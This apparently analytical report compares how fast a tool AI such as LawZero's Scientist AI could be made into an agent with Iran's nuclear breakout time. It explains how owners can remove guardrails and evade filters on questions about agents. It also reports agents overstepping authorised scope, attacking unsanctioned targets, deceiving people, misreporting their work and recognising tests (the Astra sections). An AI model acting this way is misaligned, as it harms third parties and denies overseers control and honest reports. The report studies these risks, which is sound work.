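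Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small C. If training gives no signal about the effects of answers, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. This argument only makes a small C plausible. The proof assumes that C has an upper limit, and the result follows from that assumption in a few lines of algebra. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

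The argument also assumes that nobody selected the data to steer the system's answers, and that an ideal predictor behind the same filter would be safe enough. It doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes, hostile queries, interactions between several predictors, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. The photo loop falls outside the argument, as would a harmful version of it.

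### Ratings and moves

Some critics of the 2025 paper think it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. Bengio and colleagues contrasted their goal-directed chess program with a classifier that only learns to label what it observes. But someone could train a classifier to rate chess moves. It looks like a tool when a person reads its ratings, but a program that always plays the top-rated move uses the same weights to play to win. On this view, agency depends on how people use the outputs, and no design can keep a model from becoming an agent.

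The best reply is that the outputs of a model trained only for accuracy don't depend on their effects. Suppose a programmer connects the move rater backwards, so that the computer plays the lowest-rated move. A rater trained only for accuracy keeps giving the same ratings, and the computer keeps losing. A model trained on the results of games played through the faulty connection would learn to rate bad moves highly, because the computer then plays good moves and wins. Powerful models whose outputs depend on their effects in this way are worrying because those outputs may also adapt to people's attempts to restrain them.

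Some kinds of training push towards this property more than others. Rewarding a model for a company's share price over several years would select strongly for outputs that change the world. The RL that developers use on today's language models pushes less, because it involves shorter tasks and less direct contact with the world. Scoring each answer for accuracy pushes least. Critics respond that agency is useful, so a developer who avoids it may need much more computing to reach the same ability, which could bring some agency back. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be.

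The reply holds for the move rater alone, but the rater combined with a program that plays its top-rated move does aim at winning. Defenders of Scientist AI accept that putting a predictor in a feedback loop with the world could create a dangerous agent. They argue only that people acting on a predictor's answers does not by itself make the predictor an agent.

The two sides worry partly about different things. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term *implicit agency* for goal-seeking that a model picks up in training without anyone designing it, such as resistance to being shut down. *Explicit agency* comes from a visible loop with an instruction such as "Keep acting until the task is done". Scientist AI is a plan for avoiding implicit agency, whereas converting a tool into an agent adds explicit agency.

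LawZero deliberately allows for explicit agency. Its design puts searches and tool use in separate code that people can audit, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as a current direction of its research. If the design works, a Scientist AI converted into an agent should pursue only the goal in its loop. A well-meaning owner could then control it more easily, but someone could also give it a harmful goal. Asking the estimator what an agent would do weakens this advantage, because it might then predict a person's urge for self-preservation along with their skill.

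### Which defences bind the owner

LawZero proposes several barriers to misuse. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the system and limit a public version to factual questions. They would also ban questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A second copy of Scientist AI would filter out these questions and any others whose answers would probably cause significant harm.

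The *guardrail* in the 2026 paper compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It blocks the answer if

log-odds(harm | release) − log-odds(harm | withhold) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the developer sets. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the difference is about 1.1, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would block it. A rise from 1% to 1.2% gives a difference of only about 0.2, and the answer would go out.

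The guardrail would allow every question in the photo loop, because it tests for harm and renaming files causes none. It might also miss some harmful loops. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect, and a loop combines answers in this way. They leave setting a risk budget for a whole series of answers to future work.

The ban on questions about agents is easy to evade with factual questions that don't mention one. The photo program could query the model, for each possible command, for the probability that the files will end up with the right names if that command runs next, then choose the command with the highest probability. The result is close to the program Karnofsky wrote in 2011, with the main loop Tallinn suggested adding. A filter could look for long runs of such questions, but a scientist planning an experiment might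 ask similar ones.

These barriers also require someone other than the user to control the interface. They do little against the owner of the weights, or against a thief with a copy:

| Defence | Someone using the interface | Owner of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions only, none about agents | Has to reword the questions | Can remove the rule |
| Guardrail | Can run loops that it rates as harmless | Can switch it off |
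| Restricted access | Needs permission | Already has access |
| No practice at acting | Can't retrain the weights | Can add agentic training |
| Laws and treaties | Faces penalties if caught | Faces penalties if caught |

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse, and call for legislation and international treaties as well.

Of the technical defences, only the lack of practice would take the owner much effort to overcome. Consequence invariance restricts how LawZero trains the estimator, but it doesn't stop anyone from training the weights further with RL. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure towards agency that their design is meant to avoid.

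They also argue that Scientist AI can use the same architectures as ordinary language models and keep enough information to reproduce those models' predictions. Someone could then generate text by asking for the probability of each possible next piece, picking one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. They have not tested this, but if it works, the owner can get an ordinary language model from the estimator and train it as an agent with the usual methods. DeepSWE's final RL run cost about $28,000, but its starting model already wrote ordinary text and had some practice calling tools. Turning an estimator of probabilities into a model that writes commands would be an extra step, and nobody has measured its cost.

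LawZero's short-term plan could make conversion even easier. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building a first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing leading model, because training a Scientist AI from scratch would take longer. Leading models now have extensive agentic training, and fine-tuning one to estimate risks would not necessarily erase that training. The guardrail's owner might then need little more than a scaffold to turn this tool back into an agent.

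## A working agent that was not released: GPT-6.1 Astra

Anyone with a suitable model can have an agent running within an afternoon, but they then have to find out whether they can rely on it. In September 2026 OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult jobs. The company had planned to release it in October but decided not to because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had set.

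The Astra models already had extensive agentic training. OpenAI built them to write software, operate a computer and carry out long jobs with little help. This case therefore measures the time needed to field an agent when the model is already trained to act, but not the time needed to convert a tool model that has had no such training.

### What OpenAI said and what the press reported

*The Wall Street Journal* first reported the story on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users, and said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

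The more specific findings come from the *Journal*'s report, which other outlets retold. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. The *Journal* also reported more "deceptive behaviour" than in the previous model. That phrase could cover anything from a deliberate lie to a careless summary. None of these accounts gives a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the model overstepped.

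Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, despite its faults, GPT-6.1 Astra had less "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the *Journal* that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Reinforcement learning could easily produce this conflict. If the score depends only on whether the task gets done, as it did for DeepSWE, training favours an agent that works around a restriction over one that stops and reports it. It is unclear whether this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

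Some coverage combines this story with a separate incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and other tool-using work with its most capable models. The company said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

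### The successor

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after the news of the shelving. The original release was planned for October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. The training pause may account for part of the delay. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off its models' internet access.

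OpenAI does not seem to have fixed the whole problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it did release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the document that reports the model's safety results. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. GPT-6.2 Astra may be better than GPT-6.1 Astra in this respect, but the quoted results compare it only with GPT-6 Astra.

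GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real work if the model can tell the two apart.

### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

METR, a research institute that measures how well AI models work on their own, has quantified the gap between an agent that can do a job and one that does it reliably. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with task length. A task's length is the time a person needs to complete it, and the model may be much faster or slower. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

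On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so an owner who wanted it to succeed four times in five would have had to give it tasks less than a tenth as long as those it completed half the time.

If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

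p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵇ.

The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 give b ≈ 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Extending the curve to a 90% success rate gives a task length of about seven minutes. This is only a rough guess, because a model may fail very short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would take 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months, to grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes. Models that succeed at five-hour tasks 80% of the time would therefore arrive more than a year after models that succeed half the time. Even then, they would fail one task in five, which is too many for most unsupervised work.

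These horizons are averages over many tasks. A 50% success rate could mean that the model has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The second kind of agent is much more useful, since its owner can learn which jobs to give it.

More recent figures are less certain, so the size of the gap for the strongest models is uncertain. On METR's revised set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026, but a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

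### Doing more than the task

Some tasks that were beyond AI models in 2025 are now fairly easy for the best ones. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Each model had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

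AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, two agents finished a job of many hours with no step-by-step help. But a success rate doesn't measure what else an agent does while completing a task, and that other behavior was the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

AISI had tested for that in September, before GPT-6 Astra's public release. It gave the model a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it would attack targets outside the evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the entire environment, so no action affected a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

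In 29.2% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack that nobody had requested. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks targeted the makers of software that others rely on, and some used fake identities to deceive people. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the job explicitly to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside the list, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

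The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's own test of the same model had a very different result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation based on the company's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorised target.

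| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an attack outside the evaluation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The newer model looks far safer in the first test but far more dangerous in the second. The tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so both results can be right. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably, but the model probably learned to avoid situations like the Hugging Face incident without learning to respect restrictions in general. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that the problem was gone.

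AISI's main reservation about its result is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Other models, however, have overstepped on the live internet. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took the other two.

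### An agent built in a hurry

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. The first customers got the model 27 days after the announcement. By then, OpenAI had introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of every full trajectory, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

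A team that has just converted a tool model into an agent under pressure would probably have little of this, and it would learn very little about rare faults from a few successful demonstrations. A fault that occurs in 6.3% of runs has a 52% chance of not appearing in ten runs. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in less than 1% of runs, a team needs about 300 runs without seeing it.

Those 300 runs would cost about $129,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy, and a team with enough computers could do most of them at once in two or three days. It takes longer to think of the situations in which an agent misbehaves, fix the problems they reveal and test again. OpenAI's 0% shows that even an experienced developer can easily miss a situation that matters. AISI describes the search for failures not seen in earlier models as an "urgent and open technical question".

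A government in a crisis might decide to skip most of this. GPT-6.1 Astra worked, and as far as anyone has reported, OpenAI held it back from customers in October only because it didn't meet the company's own standard. The delay was partly a choice, so it doesn't set a minimum time for fielding an agent. A product for the public also needs a higher standard than an agent that a few specialists watch closely. A government may find an agent that oversteps in one run in twenty acceptable if the alternative is losing a war.

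Whether an agent that sometimes goes too far is acceptable depends on the job. One that sorts captured documents can do little harm, but one that attacks an enemy's network could hit a hospital or a neutral country. A government trying to contain a crisis has more reason than most customers to want an agent that stays within authorised targets. If the agent also reports its actions inaccurately, commanders may not learn of a mistake in time to correct it. Without testing, the government wouldn't know whether the agent would go wrong in one run in twenty or one in three.

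Another option is to have a person approve risky actions. This gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive, and it helps only if the person has time to examine each request. An overworked officer who approves everything offers little more protection than AISI's automated reply.

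## Nuclear breakout: Iran from 2015 to 2026

GPT-6.1 Astra worked, but OpenAI would not release it. Nuclear analysts make a similar distinction between having the material for a bomb and having a usable bomb. Breakout time is only the time a country would need to make the material for one bomb, and it depends on the uranium and centrifuges the country already has. For Iran, official US estimates of breakout time fell from at least a year under a 2015 agreement to less than a week in May 2025. US intelligence agencies still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

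### Material for one bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. *Enrichment* means raising the share of uranium-235, which Iran does by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

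These percentages give a poor idea of how much work remains. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. If none of those seven is lost, reaching 3.67% means removing about 809 of the other atoms. Reaching 60% means removing another 179, and getting from there to 90% means removing only about four more. The number of atoms is only a rough measure of the work, but it shows why a stock of 60% uranium shortens breakout time so much.

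Analysts calculate breakout time roughly like this:

breakout time ≈ (work needed for one bomb − work already done on the stock) / work the centrifuges can do per month.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that enriching enough material for one bomb takes 100 units of work. If a country's stock already represents 40 of those units and its centrifuges do 5 units a month, it needs 12 months to finish. If it enriches its stock until only 5 units remain and installs enough centrifuges to do 20 units a month, it needs about a week.

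The calculation stops when the material exists, so it leaves out building and testing a device and making a weapon that a missile or aircraft can deliver. It also assumes that someone has given the order, so it can't be used to predict whether anyone will give it.

### How the 2015 agreement bought a year

The 2015 agreement, known as the JCPOA (Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action), was between Iran, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. It limited both parts of the calculation. Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, enriched to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms. This left most of the work for a bomb still to do, and restrictions on Iran's enrichment capacity meant the work would go slowly. Together, these limits meant Iran would need at least a year to make the material for one weapon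 in its declared plants. Negotiators designed them to hold for at least ten years and start expiring in January 2026.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could check both limits by weighing the gas, measuring its enrichment and counting the installed centrifuges. Other governments would therefore have had most of a year to respond if Iran had started enriching to weapons grade. The time available to respond is the breakout time minus the time it takes to notice, so a long breakout time is much less useful without monitoring.

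President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. From July 2019, the IAEA found Iran exceeding the agreement's limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring the agreement required. Ordinary inspections continued under an older treaty obligation, but *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that inspectors could no longer monitor how many centrifuges Iran was making.

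By March 2022, a State Department official put the breakout time at as little as one week. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week" in May 2025. Iran therefore spent about three years within roughly a week of having the material for a bomb without producing it. Robert Kelley of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted in Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* (2026), interpreted the decision to stop at 60% enrichment as a political message that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium.

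State Department officials expected that returning to the agreement would lengthen Iran's breakout time, but not back to a full year, because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. Engineers keep such knowledge even after their country dismantles its machines and sends its uranium abroad.

### The steps after enrichment

Official estimates of how long Iran would need to build a finished weapon changed much less than estimates of how long it would need to produce the material. Some of the later weapon estimates are public only through leaks. CSIS gives American and Israeli estimates from before June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* cites unnamed sources for US estimates from before and after the bombing.

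| Date | Who made the estimate | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | US government, in Congressional Research Service | Material for one weapon | At least 1 year |
| 2015 | US intelligence, in Congressional Research Service | All other steps | 1 year |
| March 2022 | State Department official, in Congressional Research Service | Material for one weapon | As little as 1 week |
| April 2022 | State Department official, in Congressional Research Service | All other steps | About 1 year |
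| March 2023 | General Mark Milley, in Congressional Research Service | "An actual nuclear weapon" | Several months |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency, in Congressional Research Service | Material for one weapon | Probably less than 1 week |
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence, in CSIS | Deliverable weapon | At least 3 months |
| Before June 2025 | Mossad, in CSIS | Crude device | 15 days |
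| Before June 2025 | US intelligence, in Ynet | Complete weapon, including material | 3 to 6 months |
| After June 2025 | US intelligence, in Ynet | Complete weapon, including material | 9 months to 1 year |

The total time depends on how much of the work Iran could do in parallel. If the material takes M months and everything else takes W months, the weapon takes at least the larger of the two and at most M + W. In 2015, M and W were both about 12 months, and US intelligence assumed that Iran could do both in parallel, so it put the total at about a year. By 2022, the breakout estimate, M, had fallen by a factor of about fifty, to a week, but W was still about a year, so the total was still about a year.

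If Iran could have produced the uranium and developed the weapon at the same time, as officials assumed, the 2015 limits did not delay a finished weapon at all. If it could only have done one after the other, the limits would have delayed a weapon by almost a year. Either way, they slowed uranium production, which was the part of the work inspectors could monitor best. Once a country has made enough uranium for a bomb, it can move the material to a secret location, and design work gives inspectors much less to count.

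The estimates for the remaining steps are also less certain than those for the material. The State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the one-year figure allowed for gaps in Iran's knowledge and the fastest reasonable way to fill them. Less than a year later, Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress that Iran would need several months, but he didn't explain his assumptions. Iran may have made progress in between, or Milley may have had a simpler weapon in mind.

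Iran showed some signs of progress. CSIS describes reports that by March 2024 Iran was running new computer models and experiments that could speed up work on a crude bomb. The 2024 annual US threat assessment still included the judgement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, but that sentence does not appear in other US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme from 2024 and 2025. However, the IAEA had no information in June 2025 pointing to a systematic weapons programme, and its reports indicate that Iran still lacked a viable weapon design.

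People often confuse the two times. In March 2026, Trump suggested that Iran had been two to four weeks from a nuclear weapon. According to Scientific American, this figure likely came from the time needed for enrichment, since a fully functioning Iranian complex could have turned the 60% uranium into weapons-grade material in weeks. But Trump had also claimed that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" that complex. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert at the Middlebury Institute, told the magazine that resuming enrichment would have taken months even if Iran had rebuilt its plants.

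### Fifteen days or three months

Before the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, agreed that Iran could make the material quickly, in one to two weeks by the American estimate. They disagreed about the weapon itself, which the Americans estimated would take at least three months and Mossad 15 days. CSIS attributes the difference mainly to what each side counted as finished. US analysts tend to count the time to a weapon Iran could launch, including testing and the means of delivery, whereas Israeli analysts count the time to a rudimentary device.

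The definitions address different concerns. A crude device might be enough to show that Iran had the bomb or to deter an attack. A government that fears a missile strike has more reason to care about a deliverable weapon. Israel was also more inclined to act on early signs after the intelligence failure that preceded Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, while US analysts wanted more conclusive evidence that Iran was working on a weapon.

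Fifteen days is a very short time to build even a crude device. If enrichment took one to two weeks, Iran would have had one to eight days for everything else. The estimate therefore makes sense only if Iran had already finished most of the other work or could do it during enrichment. The evidence for such advanced preparation was disputed, and the IAEA had not found that it had taken place.

Different definitions don't fully explain the differences between US government estimates either. The Congressional Research Service describes the official US timelines as ending with a device ready for a test explosion, which is less than a deliverable weapon. In 2022 the estimate for a test device was about a year, but in 2025 the estimate for a deliverable weapon was at least three months. Analysts must have changed their view of Iran's abilities or used different assumptions that they have not published.

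### A useful proxy that missed hidden plants

The Congressional Research Service calls breakout time an unclassified "proxy measure" of Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons. The negotiators' main concern was how soon Iran could have a bomb, but estimating that required secret intelligence about scientists, designs and tests. Breakout time depended mostly on quantities that inspectors could count and diplomats could discuss openly. A State Department official called it "a useful metric to help quantify" US negotiating goals. If Iran wanted to keep more centrifuges, for example, the negotiators could work out how much smaller its uranium stock would have to be to keep breakout time at a year.

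The one-year figure covered only declared plants, but the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to make material for a weapon in covert ones. A hidden plant with enough centrifuges could have shortened the real time. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran is producing weapons material in secret.

Limiting the declared stock still made the secret route harder. A hidden plant needs uranium, and if Iran had taken it from a declared site, inspectors would probably have noticed. If Iran had started with uranium that inspectors didn't know about, it would probably have had to do almost all the enrichment in secret. Before and after the agreement took effect, US and IAEA officials said they were confident they would detect an attempt through either declared or secret plants. This confidence was part of the case for using the proxy, and it depended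 on inspectors having access.

Inspectors no longer have access to the sites that matter most. In June 2025, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. More than a year later, inspectors still don't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

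Satellite images have not settled the purpose of a newer site. In November 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington described rapid construction inside a mountain at Behjatabad, midway between the nuclear sites at Isfahan and Natanz. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* that the institute thinks the site may be for missiles or other major weapons but could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Iran has built many fortified sites, so another one is weak evidence of secret enrichment.

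### After the strikes

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, made with low confidence, estimated that the strikes had set Iran back by months. Newsday reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe told lawmakers that Iran would need years to overcome the loss of its only plant for converting uranium to metal. US intelligence agencies later estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a complete weapon, so they presumably think it could work around the loss of that plant.

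Soon after the strikes, CSIS estimated how long Iran would need to produce the material for one weapon, not counting the time to build the weapon. If Iran could reach its whole uranium stock and had thousands of centrifuges in storage, it might need one to three months. If its more highly enriched uranium was destroyed or out of reach, it would need at least six to twelve months. Both estimates assume that Iran has undeclared centrifuges, which nobody outside the country can count.

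The war that began on 28 February 2026 did not change the US estimate of how long Iran would need to build a complete weapon. Ynet's sources explain that US attacks concentrated on conventional military targets. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, told reporters that Iran still had all of its nuclear material "as far as we know", probably deep underground.

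The estimate could be too short, because Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. A country that keeps every document may still lose the people who know how to make the work succeed. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, argues that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed".

### Uranium that nobody can check

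On 13 November 2026, the IAEA told governments in a report that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are unknown. The two amounts together weigh at least thirty times what the 2015 agreement allowed. The IAEA calculates that the highly enriched uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

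Much of this uranium is probably still where it was before the bombing. The IAEA believes about half of the 60% stock was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March 2026 that the enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. US and Iranian officials have said that Iran did not resume enrichment in 2026. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that Iran showed no sign of trying to repair or rebuild its damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

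Satellites can't see into the tunnels. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) describes images of regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan complex. The traffic could be anything from guards changing shifts to people moving uranium. IAEA guidelines normally require monthly inspections of highly enriched uranium, but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to carry them out for well over a year.

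This makes any current breakout estimate much less useful. Before June 2025, breakout would probably have taken less than a week, so Iran could in principle have finished between two monthly checks. But the IAEA was then carrying out near-daily inspections in Iran, which gave other governments a reasonable chance of noticing in time. Iran would probably need longer now that its known plants are in ruins, but much of that time could pass before anyone found out. The Congressional Research Service calls the current timeline for the remaining steps unclear.

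Inspections did not seem close to resuming in late 2026. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In a joint statement that month, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that no technical or safety problem prevented inspectors from returning (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Iran refuses to discuss their return as long as the United States threatens further attacks. On 29 November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

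Reviving the 2015 limits would not be enough either. Grossi said in April that the old agreement "could not constitute a basis" for a new one because Iran's programme had changed too much (UN Geneva, 2026). Inspectors had sealed about 440 kg of uranium on their last visit, and he wanted them to return to check that the seals were still in place.

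## AI breakout time from three starting points

Official estimates for Iran separated the time needed to produce the nuclear material from the time needed for the other steps to a weapon. People who argue about how fast a tool model could become an agent rarely make a similar distinction, so one person may be starting from a chat product and another from a country with no model.

Suppose a government or company has deployed only tool models and now orders an agent for one kind of work. Its engineers have to write a scaffold, train the model if it can't yet act, test the result and connect it to live systems. They also need chips to run the agent. The table gives a low and a high figure for each stage. "M" marks a measured time, "A" marks an assumption, and anything shorter than a day counts as one day.

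| Stage | Model already trained to act | Strong model never trained to act | No strong model yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting chips | 0 (A) to 1 month (A) | 0 (A) to 1 month (A) | 0 (A) to 12 months (A) |
| Pretraining | none | none | 3 months (M) to 6 months (A) |
| Scaffold and tools | 1 day (A) to 16 days (M) | 1 day (A) to 16 days (M) | 1 day (A) to 16 days (M) |
| Agentic training | 0 (A) to 4 weeks (A) | 1 day (M) to 6 months (A) | 1 day (M) to 6 months (A) |
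| Testing | 2 days (A) to 50 days (M) | 2 days (A) to 50 days (M) | 2 days (A) to 50 days (M) |
| Connection to live systems | 1 day (A) to 3 months (A) | 1 day (A) to 3 months (A) | 1 day (A) to 3 months (A) |
| Total, with stages overlapping | 3 days to 3 months | 4 days to 8 months | 3 months to about 2 years |

### Where the figures come from

A developer can install a minimal scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent in an afternoon. One person wrote Auto-GPT when no such program was popular, and it appeared sixteen days after GPT-4.

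A model already trained to act as an agent may need no further training. If it has to learn an unfamiliar scaffold, as GLM-4.5 did in the LIMI project, making the training demonstrations might take four weeks.

The one-day figure for a strong model never trained to act comes from *Memento No More* (2025), which describes training Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B to work without hints it had previously needed in its input. Training took 19.75 hours for one tool-use benchmark and 32.5 hours for another, and the trained model finished tasks about four times as fast as the original did with the hints. One day is probably too low for a model that has never used tools, because these hours cover only the training itself and Meta had already given Llama 3.1 some training in tool use. DeepSWE's final training run took six days. An owner who must first build thousands of scored tasks might need six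 months, though nobody seems to have timed this.

Two days is about the length of one long test. GPT-6 Astra's median run in AISI's simulated company network took 42.6 hours, and an owner with enough chips can start hundreds of such runs at once. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its tests. OpenAI was also finishing the new model during that time, so fifty days is how long it took to replace the failed agent.

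The figures for connection are the weakest in the table, and the three-month figure is a guess. A chat product that already reads its customers' files may need little more than permission to change them. A hospital's agent needs accounts, access rules and a way to work with old software, and several departments may have to approve it.

Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A group that accepts a less capable model could train it faster. Pretraining Qwen3-32B took roughly 4.8 million chip-hours by the earlier estimate, which 10,000 H100s could supply in 20 days. A group without a data centre has to build one first. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest build of a frontier data centre took about four months,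 and the fastest plan for a gigawatt site is 12 months. Building projects often run late, so a gigawatt site could take longer than that.

### What can overlap

Engineers can write the scaffold while pretraining is under way, and arrange accounts and chips while the agent trains. But reinforcement learning can't start until there is a scaffold to produce attempts, and the final tests need a trained model. If the owner did the stages one after another, the high total would rise from three months to seven for a model already trained to act, and from eight months to twelve for a strong model never trained to act.

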